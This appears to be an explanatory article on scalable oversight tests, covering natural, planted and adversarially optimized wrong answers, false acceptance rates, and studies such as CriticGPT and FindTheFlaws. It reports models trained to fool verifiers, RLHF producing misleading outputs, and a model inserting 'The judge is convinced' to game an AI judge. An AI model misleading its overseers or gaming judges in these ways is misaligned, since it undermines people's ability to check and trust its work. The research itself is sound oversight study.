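# Natural, planted and adversarially optimized wrong answers in tests of whether AI outputs can be checked

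## What a checkability test measures and where its wrong answers come from

A checkability test measures how well a person, or a weaker AI model, can tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones. Researchers run these tests because large language models now write code, proofs and arguments that many of their users could not have written, and somebody still has to decide whether to rely on the result. The study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system is called scalable oversight.

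The judge in such a test is whoever decides whether an output is correct, such as a paid contractor, a programmer or a second model. A verifier is a model trained to judge outputs by scoring how likely a solution is to be correct. Checkability is how well a judge can accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones without solving the task alone. It depends partly on the output format, since a bare answer, a step-by-step solution and a debate between two models give the judge different information.

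### The basic experiment

The experimenter starts with a question that has a gold label, meaning a trusted judgment of which answers are correct. A model produces an output, and a judge with limited time, skill or information reads it and accepts or rejects it. The experimenter then compares the judge's decision with the label.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built two versions of the test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, the judge has three minutes with a long passage from the reading-comprehension benchmark QuALITY, a question with two candidate answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. The gold label comes from three to five people who worked without a time limit. In the second, the judge has ten minutes to check a model-written solution to a programming problem, and may write and run test cases. The program counts as correct if it passes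 all the tests that the APPS benchmark supplies for the problem (34 on average). Judges rate their confidence that the output is correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counts as acceptance.

Researchers handicap the judge deliberately, because a judge with unlimited time could work out the answer from scratch, and the test would then measure the judge's own skill. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution to a grade-school mathematics problem. Debate experiments often withhold information instead. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), two debaters read the source text, and the judge sees only the transcript of their debate.

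Gold labels can also be faulty. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) labelled solutions by the final answer alone, and notes that some solutions reach the right number through bad reasoning. The rest of this section uses this example question: a shop sells pens at 3 for $2, so what do 12 pens cost? The answer is $8, because 12 pens make four sets of three. A solution that multiplies 3 by 2 and then adds 2 also gets $8. A final-answer label marks that solution correct, so a judge's decision to reject it counts as an error.

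### Detection rate and false acceptance rate

Suppose a judge sees 100 wrong answers and accepts 20 of them. The false acceptance rate, which several papers call the false positive rate, is 20%. The detection rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, is 80%. Both rates are based only on wrong answers, so a judge who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. A test therefore also needs to measure the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

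A third quantity is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate: the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, keep the two apart. They write ε for the probability that a verifier accepts a solution given that it is wrong, and α for the share of solutions that are correct. If the verifier passes every correct solution, the share of wrong solutions among those it accepts is

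(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

If the verifier's false acceptance rate ε is 10% and half of all solutions are correct, about 9% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If only a tenth are correct, about 47% of the accepted solutions are wrong. Rao and colleagues had human experts re-check solutions that a verifier had passed. The experts found 28% of them wrong on problems where the model needed two attempts to get a mix of passes and failures, 35% where it needed three or four, and 49% where it needed five to eight. Because these are percentages of accepted solutions, they could rise as the share of correct solutions fell, even if the false acceptance rate stayed fixed.

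The false acceptance rate is an average, and an average needs something to range over. Call the judge J, the output format F, and the source of wrong answers D. More exactly, D is a probability distribution over pairs (x, z), where x is a question and z an incorrect output for it. Then

false acceptance rate (J, F, D) = probability that J accepts z in format F, with (x, z) drawn from D.

A statement such as "this judge catches 90% of errors" is incomplete unless it specifies which errors, on which questions and in what form, because the rate depends on all three together.

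*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports an experiment in which the judge stays the same and D changes. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers to the 198 science questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark. When the larger model answered as best it could, it began with a wrong answer on 47 questions, and the judge accepted 7 of those answers without revision (14.9%). The researchers then gave the larger model the correct answer to each question and told it to defend a plausible wrong one. The judge accepted 12 of 198 (6.1%). When they also told the larger model that the judge was a smaller model and instructed it to keep the defence convincing, the judge accepted 18 of 198 (9.1%), but the increase was not statistically significant.

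These figures do not support a ranking of error sources. Seven acceptances is a small count, and the source of the error is not the only difference between conditions, because one covers only the 47 questions that the larger model missed while the other two cover all 198. The questions alone can matter a great deal. On a harder benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, the same judge accepted 134 of the same model's 417 wrong initial answers (32.1%). It accepted only 24 of 96 correct ones (25.0%), so its acceptance gave no reason to believe an answer.

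### Completeness and soundness

The theory of interactive proofs places a stronger demand on the judge. In this branch of computer science, a powerful and untrusted prover argues for a claim before a judge with far less computing power. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the two textbook conditions. Completeness requires an honest prover who, on every question, gets the judge to accept the correct answer with probability 1. Soundness requires that, for every prover, every question and every incorrect answer, the judge accepts with probability at most s, which is called the soundness error.

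Because soundness is defined with the word "every", it does not depend on D. A judge with a 5% false acceptance rate might accept each wrong answer one time in twenty, or it might always reject nineteen kinds of error and always accept the twentieth. If the kinds are equally common, the average is the same. In the second case, however, the soundness error is 100%, and a prover who finds the twentieth kind can use it on every question where it fits. A false acceptance rate measured on some D is therefore a lower bound, subject to sampling noise, on the soundness error for any class of provers able to produce those answers, but it is not an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues note the same limit on their own figures of 6.1% and 9.1%, which cover two particular deceptive strategies and do not estimate a bound over all such strategies.

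A ceiling on the risk of accepting a wrong answer has to come from the structure of the task. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that must meet a list of requirements, such as never giving a speaker two sessions at once. If the schedule breaks at least one of 100 requirements and the organizer checks one at random, the check exposes the fault with probability at least 1/100, whatever argument the model produces for the schedule. But an organizer who carries out each check correctly nine times in ten needs more than 300 passed checks to hold the risk of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%.

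Few tasks offer even that much, and experimenters use looser definitions. For Kirchner and colleagues, completeness means that a helpful model gives correct answers and the judge accepts them. Their definition of soundness covers only adversaries from the same family of models as the helpful one because, they argue, those are the models whose answers one wants to use. They grant that neither people nor neural networks will meet this condition perfectly. In practice, they look for a low false acceptance rate on wrong solutions that an adversary finds with limited optimization. This is again an average over some D, but here the adversary has built D.

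### Four wrong answers to one question

The following four incorrect answers to the pens question each illustrate a different source of D that experimenters use.

| Source | What reaches the judge |
|---|---|
| Natural error | "3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, so each pen costs $1.50. 12 × $1.50 = $18." |
| Planted error | "12 pens make 12 ÷ 3 = 5 sets of three. Each set costs $2, so the total is 5 × $2 = $10." |
| Assigned wrong answer | "The 3 is a minimum purchase. A customer who takes at least three pens pays $2 for each, so 12 pens cost $24." |
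| Optimized wrong answer | "One pen costs $2 ÷ 3 = $0.67. 12 × $0.67 = $8.04. Check: $8.04 ÷ 12 = $0.67, which matches." |

The first wrong answer is a slip by a model that was trying to solve the problem but divided the wrong way round. The experimenter chose the model and the question but not the error, and nobody optimized the solution to look right to a judge. The gold label shows that $18 is wrong but not where the error is, so if the test asks judges to point to the error, somebody must first find it by reading the solution. This is easy for one line of arithmetic, but a long program requires a skilled reader, who may also miss the error.

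A person or a program made the second answer by taking the correct solution, changing the 4 in one step to a 5, and carrying the change through the later steps. The experimenter controls the type, number and location of the errors and has a record of the locations from the start, so they can test whether the judge found the planted error or rejected the output for some other reason. How convincing the wrong answer looks depends on the instructions. A script that swaps digits at random does nothing to disguise the error, but a person paid to be subtle may work hard to disguise it.

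The third answer comes from a debater, or from a lone adviser in what researchers call a consultancy, where the judge hears no opponent. The experimenter fixes the conclusion, $24, and the adviser chooses the argument. Here all the arithmetic is right, and the error is in the interpretation of the shop's offer. The experimenter knows that the conclusion is false but has no record of which step is wrong. The pressure to convince is explicit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) prints the instructions for its model debaters, which make persuading the judge the goal and add, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement."

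The fourth answer comes from selecting for high scores, without anyone deciding that it should be wrong. Suppose a model writes several hundred solutions and a checker scores each one. Most of the high scores go to solutions that end at $8. The highest-scoring wrong solution rounds the price of a pen to the nearest cent, shows its working and finishes with a check that works out. Cobbe and colleagues used this kind of selection to get better answers, sampling many solutions to each problem and returning the one that their verifier scored highest. Accuracy rose with the number of samples up to 400 and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the growing risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for standard selection, which it compares with a more recent method.

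In this case the generating model makes the error, and the checker's weaknesses determine which error survives. The error is as hard to locate as any other slip. The pressure to convince comes from the selection and grows with the number of candidates. The same $8.04 solution would be a natural error if the model had written it on its first and only attempt. It is an optimized wrong answer because of how it reached the judge, so a test has to report how its wrong answers were produced as well as what they look like.

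### Training on human feedback, and sources that mix

Unlike selection, training changes the model, and the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model over many rounds so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model. Wen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "reward" here: whether the output is correct, what a human rater with limited time thinks of it, and what the reward model predicts. Training optimizes the third. If raters overlook a certain type of error, a reward model trained on their ratings may score outputs with that error well, and training can then make the error more common without anyone intending it.

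An AI judge can replace the human raters, with similar risks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained to persuade a weakened AI judge, without an opponent, began adding remarks such as "The judge is convinced" to its arguments. Such remarks are addressed to the judge and do nothing to solve the problem.

The four sources are harder to separate in experiments than in theory. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant bugs in model-written code and asked them to confirm that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They did not enforce this rule strictly, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. These planted errors were therefore also selected for being hard to catch. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, debaters defend assigned answers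 using strategies that the experimenters optimized to persuade the judge. Prover–verifier games go further by training a model in a "sneaky" role to write wrong solutions that a verifier will accept. A later variant, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), gives the sneaky model the correct answer so that it can avoid that answer without having to solve the problem.

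Even natural errors can be shaped by earlier optimization. McAleese and colleagues took theirs from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already trained on human ratings. These errors are natural in the sense that nobody was trying to fool the judge when ChatGPT wrote the faulty programs. But its earlier training had favoured whatever raters approved of, perhaps including some of what they failed to notice.

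## Two critique studies: model mistakes, misleading summaries and inserted bugs

OpenAI published two studies, one on summaries in 2022 and one on computer code in 2024, in which people reviewed natural and planted errors. Both studies tested critics, which are models that read an answer and write comments on its flaws. A human judge can then check these comments against the answer. OpenAI has long since replaced the models behind these critics, so their scores are out of date. The studies are still useful because the researchers described how they obtained both kinds of error and how people coped with them.

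### Summaries written to mislead

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used a task they call topic-based summarization. A contractor reads a passage, such as a short story, a Wikipedia article or a news page, and asks for a summary of one aspect of it, for instance what it says about the reliability of earthquake predictions. The summary is at most a paragraph long. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on human examples so that the same model could write and criticize these summaries.

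The researchers collected three summaries for each test question. Their best model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, one honest and one with a deliberate flaw. The instructions for the misleading summary asked for something clearly wrong that would still take a reader a long time to recognize as wrong. Contractors could contradict a detail that was hard to find or that the passage only implied, or they could leave out an important point that readers easily overlook. They also wrote down the intended flaw, usually just one per summary. These notes, which the researchers call intended critiques, served as an answer key.

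Six judges then worked on each question, one for each combination of summary and condition. None had seen the passage before. They had to write as many different criticisms of the summary as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed, and rate the summary from 1 to 7. Three judges had no help, while the other three saw up to eight critiques written by the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The researchers set no time limit. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short account of the study, says evaluating a summary takes about ten minutes.

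Judges who saw model critiques found about 50% more flaws than judges who didn't. A chart of the counts shows this gain for all three sources of summaries. In an earlier run, judges wrote 0.74 criticisms per summary on their own, 1.06 when they saw four model critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight.

Unassisted judges criticized 54% of the model-written summaries, and assisted judges criticized 78%. The average rating was 5.6 without assistance and 4.9 with it. If all those criticisms were valid, at least 78% of the summaries had a flaw, and unassisted judges detected at most 54/78, or 69%, of the flawed ones. But nobody knows how many of the criticisms were valid. The largest increase was in flaws that the judges classed as minor, and a judge who sees eight complaints about a sound summary may well accept an invalid one.

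The researchers used the misleading summaries to check for this. They asked the contractor who had written each one whether the judges had found the intended flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Judges without critiques | Judges with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intended flaw | 27% (± 5) | 45% (± 5) |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 (± 0.07) | 0.96 (± 0.09) |
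| Valid and novel criticisms per summary | 0.18 (± 0.05) | 0.24 (± 0.06) |
| Share of criticisms that the author considered valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of valid criticisms barely changed, so the assisted judges were not simply accepting more bad ones. But even with eight critiques and no time limit, they missed the intended flaw more than half the time.

Finding the intended flaw is a stricter test than rejecting the summary. One question was about the duties of two government bodies in Azerbaijan. The honest summary mentioned the prevention of offences "by the police service and ministry staff". In the misleading version, the contractor replaced the police service with judges. The unassisted judge missed the planted error and complained only that the summary left out some other duties, which was equally true of the honest version. The assisted judge adopted a model critique that identified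 the right sentence. Both judges rated the misleading summary 5 out of 7, so the ratings alone would not have shown that only one of them had found the error.

Many of the planted flaws were much less subtle. The paper prints ten randomly chosen questions from the cases where assisted judges made some use of the critiques. In two of these, the contractor's misleading summary is blank, which is correct only if the passage contains nothing on the topic. In another, the whole summary reads "Severus is ambitious and greedy." But neither judge caught the omission in a summary of the Isle of Man Treasury's work, where the contractor had deleted one closing sentence saying that the department has almost 50 responsibilities. The natural errors vary just as widely. The model left two of its own ten summaries blank, though the passages did answer the questions, and it summarized the arrest of a girl's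 father by saying that she was afraid soldiers would take her candy.

The 54% for model summaries and the 27% for misleading ones measure different things, so they don't show that natural errors are twice as easy to catch. The 54% is the share of all model summaries, including sound ones, in which a judge found any fault, large or small, while the 27% is the share of known flaws that a judge located. Calculating a detection rate for the natural errors would require a list of the flaws in each model summary, and no such list existed.

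An Alignment Forum commentary on the study, with almost the same title as OpenAI's own account, *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, calls the misleading summaries the cleanest evaluation in the paper for this reason. Its author expects critiques to help about as much with the natural errors in model-written summaries but considers this much harder to measure. Saunders and colleagues had tried a more direct design early on, in which judges compared summaries and the combined opinion of five unassisted people served as the gold label. Human-written critiques significantly improved a single judge's accuracy, but the improvement from model-written critiques was within the noise. The researchers dropped the design because it took too much labelling to see any effect.

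The researchers also used the misleading summaries to test a model as the judge. Given an honest and a misleading summary of the same material, the model had to pick the honest one. The researchers suspected that a model trained to predict flaws might learn to recognize individual contractors by their writing style and guess which of them were careless. Comparing two summaries by the same person keeps that guess from helping the model. The model did better when it scored the two summaries directly than when it wrote critiques of each and scored the critiques, however many critiques it wrote.

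Another difficulty is that natural errors change whenever the model does. The share of summaries in which judges found no fault rose from under 15% for the weakest models in the study to over 30% for the strongest. Flawed summaries from stronger models were also harder to criticize, in that people found a smaller share of any given critic's critiques helpful. A detection rate measured on one model's natural errors is therefore a poor guide to the rate for its successor. A set of planted errors can stay the same for years, although it may resemble the errors of current models less and less.

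### Tampering with model-written code

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a critic for code, from a model in the GPT-4 family. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, whereas the earlier critic had learned by imitating human critiques. Most of CriticGPT's training material came from a procedure they call tampering.

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, a contractor started with a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, and edited a subtle bug into the answer. The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. After the bug went through the three-attempt check against an AI critic, the same contractor ranked four critiques of the altered program, three written by a model and one that the researchers had assembled from the contractor's description. One person did all of this because, according to the paper,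 someone who has just inserted a bug can easily tell whether a critique has caught it.

The check is lenient because a bug passes if the critic misses it in any one of three attempts. If the critic catches a certain bug with probability c on each independent attempt, the bug passes with probability 1 − c³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes 87.5% of the time, and one that it catches 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time. The check therefore mainly removes bugs that the critic catches almost every time. A contractor whose bug failed could also edit the code again. The researchers replaced the critic twice during the months of data collection, so contractors worked first against ChatGPT and later against an early CriticGPT.

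ChatGPT produced plenty of bugs by itself, but the researchers also used inserted bugs, mainly because people could not reliably tell good critiques of ordinary code from bad ones. Contractors struggled to verify obscure claims, they missed important bugs that a critique had also missed, and style influenced their preferences. Much of the code also had no serious bug. When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques on low-rated code from ChatGPT's training data, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed considerably more when the code had an inserted bug and they had a description of it. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, although this result comes from an automated evaluation that used GPT-4 in place of human raters.

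Planting errors risks leaving traces of the editing. If contractors tended to cut comments short or change variable names in a characteristic way, a judge could spot the tampered programs without understanding them. To look for these traces, McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators, which are models that read a program and estimate the probability that it is good. They trained them on pairs of good and bad programs, along with a large amount of code from other sources. Small discriminators did poorly at separating tampered from untampered code, and performance improved smoothly with size.

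The small models' failure is good evidence against a crude giveaway. The larger models' success is harder to interpret, because a large model could get the same score by recognizing bugs or by picking up faint signs of editing. The discriminators' scores were also of little use for predicting what a critic would catch. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

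Moreover, the discriminators compared edited code with unedited code, rather than planted bugs with natural ones. A tampered program can look like ChatGPT's own work in every line and still contain a kind of bug that ChatGPT rarely produces.

### Inserted bugs and detected bugs

The study uses two test sets for that comparison. Almost all of the code came from questions and answers that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, restricted to answers that were at least half Python. "Human Inserted Bugs" contains tampered programs that the researchers kept out of training. "Human Detected Bugs" contains answers in which ChatGPT made its own coding mistakes and to which a contractor had previously given a low score, pointing out a clear problem.

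| | Human Inserted Bugs | Human Detected Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the error | A contractor, by editing ChatGPT's code | ChatGPT |
| How the researchers knew about it | The contractor's own description | An earlier reviewer's description |
| Filter on difficulty | A critic should miss it at least once in three attempts | A person must have caught it |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| How often raters considered a human review comprehensive | Less often | More often |
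| How often raters preferred a model's critique to a human's | More than 80% | 62.8% |

The comparisons of severity and human reviews support the researchers' description of the two sets. They regard the inserted bugs as more serious and harder for people to catch, but not typical of the mistakes models make. The detected bugs are closer to natural mistakes but easier to catch, because a person had already caught each one.

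Contractors who rated outputs for ChatGPT's training wrote the human reviews. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they declined 4% of tasks. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them, but they could see the description of the known bug.

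Both percentages in the last row of the table are preference rates, not detection rates. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a paper on automated code review, makes the same observation about the study's results on natural bugs. A rater may prefer a critique because it catches the known bug, or because it is more thorough or reads better. For the inserted bugs, the researchers also charted how often each reviewer caught the bug. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than the contractors did, and so did ChatGPT when given a suitable prompt but no special training as a critic.

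Part of this advantage came from the number of comments. The largest factor holding back human reviews was that contractors made fewer comments when they worked alone, followed by gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then the difficulty of the bugs. A critique with more claims is more likely to include the right one, but also a false one. For its standard results, CriticGPT generated 28 candidate critiques per program and selected among them with a score that rewarded both quality and length. The selected critique commented on four places in the code on average. On the detected bugs, human reviews contained far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critiques of either model.

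Every program in both sets has a known bug, so the sets cannot measure how often a judge accepts correct code. This makes false claims matter even more, and the ratings for invented bugs provide some of the missing information.

The drop from above 80% on inserted bugs to 62.8% on detected bugs also does not show that natural bugs are harder for a critic, because either of two features of the design could have caused it. CriticGPT had trained mostly on tampered programs, which gave it an advantage on the inserted bugs. The contractors had an advantage on the detected bugs, because people from the same workforce had selected those bugs by catching them. The experiment has no condition that separates the two effects.

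Direct evidence for the effect of training comes from a comparison of ChatGPT with a version of CriticGPT that had the reinforcement learning but not the search for longer critiques. Relative to ChatGPT, this version did better on inserted bugs than on detected ones, and the researchers report that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On the detected bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. But ChatGPT had much more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount, the critic made fewer false claims and missed less, even on the detected bugs. So training on planted errors also helped with natural ones, but a score on the planted errors alone would have exaggerated the improvement.

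McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted and natural bugs among the main limitations of their work. They suggest training models to insert the bugs, which they hope would make the results more like a model's usual output. The sneaky models in prover–verifier games are close to what they suggest.

Critics have improved since. In a later account of the code reviewer in its Codex programming tool, OpenAI says CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use. CriticGPT saw one short program at a time, while the Codex reviewer has access to all the files of a software project and can run code. With that access, GPT-5.1-Codex found more of the real bugs than GPT-5 did and raised fewer spurious issues. There is still a trade-off between catching bugs and raising false alarms, and developers can set the reviewer to report only critical problems or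 as many findings as possible.

### Errors that nobody had caught

The set of detected bugs includes only those that somebody noticed, so it leaves out the bugs that matter most in a test of checkability, the ones people miss. Better critics do not fix this problem, which affects any collection of natural errors that relies on reviewers to find them.

The size of the resulting bias is easy to work out. Let p(e) be the probability that the first reviewer catches error e, and q(e) the probability that the judge under test catches it. Averaged over all the errors that the model makes, the judge's detection rate is E[q]. But the first reviewer passes on each error only with probability p(e), so easily caught errors make up more of the test set than of the model's output. If the two people's successes on any given error are independent, the test yields

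E[pq] / E[p] = E[q] + Cov(p, q) / E[p].

The second term is the bias, which is positive whenever the judge tends to catch the same errors as the first reviewer. If the judge comes from the same workforce and is as likely as the first reviewer to catch each error, then q = p, the covariance becomes a variance, and the bias cannot be negative.

Suppose half of a model's errors are obvious, and a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each one, while the other half are subtle, with a 10% chance. The true detection rate is 50%. In a set of errors that a first reviewer has caught, nine out of ten are obvious, so a second reviewer with the same abilities catches 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of them. The rate is higher only because the test set leaves out the errors the first reviewer missed, most of them subtle.

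An unassisted judge found the intended flaw in the misleading summaries 27% of the time. If natural errors were equally hard to find, researchers who relied on one such reader to collect them would miss nearly three quarters. The contractors hid the flaws in the summaries on purpose, though, so the share missed may be lower for a model's natural errors.

McAleese and colleagues also have evidence on natural errors. They took a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless" and had CriticGPT write one critique of each answer. When a critique reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In total, CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in these answers. Most of the tasks did not involve code,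 although CriticGPT had been trained to critique code.

The 24% applies only to answers that the critic had flagged, so it is not the error rate of the "flawless" data. The researchers acknowledge that a persuasive critique may also have convinced some of those reviewers of an error that was not there, and there was no gold label to check against. For comparison, they had a second contractor rate "flawless" answers without any critique, and 6% of the answers received a similarly poor rating. This is probably an underestimate of what the original reviewer had missed, because the second contractor had no help either and is likely to have overlooked many of the same errors. None of these errors could have entered the set of detected bugs, which required a low rating from the original reviewer.

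Testing a judge on already-caught errors can also make it look worse than it is. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for finding bugs in whole repositories, scores models against the bugs that a project's maintainers later fixed. The best of the ten models tested found 20.8% of these bugs, and most of what the models reported was not on the maintainers' list. A separate panel of AI judges rated most of the unlisted findings as real bugs, though this verdict needs some caution because AI judges may share the biases of the AI reviewers they are checking. The models mostly found local faults, such as a wrong comparison or an empty input that the program could not handle. The maintainers had more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs and errors in the parts of the software that other programs use. In the formula above, the covariance is negative when a judge's strengths differ enough from the first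 reviewer's, and the test then underrates the judge.

For some tasks, natural errors can be labelled without anyone having to notice them. Programming competitions, for example, have test suites. McAleese and colleagues also tried this approach. They repeatedly sampled ChatGPT's answers to hard competition problems until they had a passing and a failing program for the same problem, then gave both to contractors from the same workforce as before. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which program was correct and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder, and critiques from an early critic of GPT-4 size did not help significantly. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had drawn a great many samples to get the solutions but only one critique of each.

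## Error-detection benchmarks built from real mistakes and from edited text

Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues collected wrong answers for their own experiments. Other researchers publish such collections as benchmarks for testing judges. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of long solutions, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. Almost every dataset uses a different method of obtaining errors, so the collection is useful for seeing how the method affects the difficulty of the test.

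### The five datasets of FindTheFlaws

Adversarial MedQA contains natural errors. A version of GPT-4 answered multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and the researchers selected 319 questions so that 80% of its answers were wrong, the same error rate expected from guessing among five options. Two clinicians assessed each answer without seeing the answer key. They could search the internet and took a median of 29 minutes per question.

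An error can enter the dataset without anyone noticing it, because the answer key determines which answers are wrong. This avoids the main bias in OpenAI's set of detected bugs. But on 97 questions neither clinician chose the answer in the key, and the researchers could not tell whether the clinicians or the key was wrong. They excluded these questions from the scores, which probably removed some of the hardest errors along with the faulty labels. On the remaining 222 questions, a single clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers but rejected only 44% of the wrong ones.

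The clinicians' expectations may also have mattered. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told them that the model did poorly on this set. The clinician who reviewed every question agreed with the model 69% of the time before the warning and 58% of the time after it. The other clinicians' agreement did not change significantly.

Modified TheoremQA contains planted errors. GPT-4 corrupted one step in each expert-written solution to a set of university-level problems, mostly in mathematics and science, and recorded where the error was and how it affected the answer. The researchers reviewed every case by hand and kept 95. Four of these corrupted solutions still reach the right answer.

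The flawed solutions in GPQA Diamond Plus are also planted, but they were written to mislead. GPT-4 drafted an argument for a wrong answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions, and experts, most of them with PhDs, revised 165 of the drafts. The researchers asked for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had a calculator and time to search the internet. They also wanted each solution to have a clear first error that other experts would agree on, which makes it harder to keep the errors subtle. In 19 cases the researchers changed the answer options, most often because an expert could not make a convincing case for any of the original wrong ones.

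For Python650, GPT-4 inserted bugs into programs that people had written for coding competitions. The researchers ran each program on test cases to confirm that it failed, then kept 325 programs whose bugs GPT-4 had missed when asked to look for them. OpenAI screened the bugs for CriticGPT in a similar way. This screening selects errors that are hard for the screening model, but not necessarily for later models. GPT-4o rejected 58% of the flawed programs, and o3-mini rejected 98%.

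The fifth dataset, CELS, covers law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For every question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote one argument for each of two opposing answers, so half of the 452 arguments defend an assigned wrong answer. At least two specialists marked every sentence. The scores leave out sentences on which the specialists disagreed, including about a fifth of the sentences on surgery. If the specialists disagreed mostly about subtle errors, leaving those sentences out makes the test easier.

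Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) later published a shorter version of *FindTheFlaws* at the AAAI conference, with results for newer models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. The table shows the share of flawed items in which the best model identified the same error as the expert.

| Dataset | Source of the flaws | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Natural errors | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
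| Modified TheoremQA | Planted by GPT-4 | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3, also shown the correct solution) |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Planted to mislead, mostly revised by experts | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3, also shown the correct solution) |
| Python650, arguments for the wrong verdict on a program | GPT-4's reasoning, sometimes prompted towards that verdict | 76.8% | 59.6% (one programmer) |
| CELS, Lojban | Arguments for assigned answers | 86.6% | 86.7% (one expert) |
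| CELS, surgery | Arguments for assigned answers | 81.9% | 84.6% (majority of three clinicians) |

The lowest score is on the solutions that experts revised to mislead, which suggests that the revisions lowered it. But the datasets also differ in subject and type of annotation, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the errors' source.

### Why a judge should name the real flaw

Most of the experiments that Recchia and colleagues review score only the judge's verdict. A judge that rejects a wrong solution is therefore scored as correct even if it cites a fault that does not exist or rejects most solutions. Such a rejection gives little reason to expect that the judge will catch the next error, especially on a harder problem, so Recchia and colleagues compare the judge's explanation with the expert's note.

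On GPQA Diamond Plus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 183 of the 191 flawed solutions, a detection rate of 95.8%, but named the expert's error in only 102 of them (53.4%). It therefore gave a different reason for at least 81 of its 183 correct rejections. It also rejected 119 of the 191 correct solutions, so much of its high detection rate came from a general tendency to reject solutions.

Models with similarly accurate verdicts can also differ widely in how often they identify the actual error. On the same dataset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right verdict 75% of the time and GPT-4o 70%, but Claude named the error the expert had identified in 65% of the flawed solutions and GPT-4o in 41%.

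These naming scores are less exact than the verdicts. A Claude model judged whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and it may favour certain styles of explanation. Experts can also disagree about which error matters or where it begins. Even when o3 could compare the flawed solution with the correct one, it identified the same first error as the expert only 78.5% of the time. Some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 81 mismatches may therefore be reasonable descriptions of a flawed passage.

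The Python dataset gives more direct evidence that correct verdicts can come with bad reasons. GPT-4 wrote arguments for and against each program's correctness, and pairs of programmers checked them. Of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict, 323 had a problem in their reasoning. In a separate test, models had to find what was wrong with arguments of this kind. The best model in the 2026 version matched the programmers' criticisms in 40.1% of cases, compared with 26.4% for humans. The researchers' analysis of the failures suggests that flaws are easier to find when the conclusion is also wrong. Given the low human score, part of the difficulty may be deciding which criticism counts as the right one.

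### Real mistakes against controlled edits

In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) wanted to use only errors that models had really made, because they thought artificial mistakes could not show how a judge performs in realistic settings. But strong models make few mistakes on easy tasks, and labels for expert tasks are costly and hard to trust. They therefore designed three tasks that are hard for models but that people can check with high-school mathematics and Wikipedia.

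In one task, the model writes a mathematics problem that meets a list of requirements and then solves it. In another, it checks each part of a claim against evidence. In the third, it decides whether a factual question can be answered. GPT-4 had inserted small factual mistakes into some of these questions, so a planted error in the question could cause a natural error in the answer.

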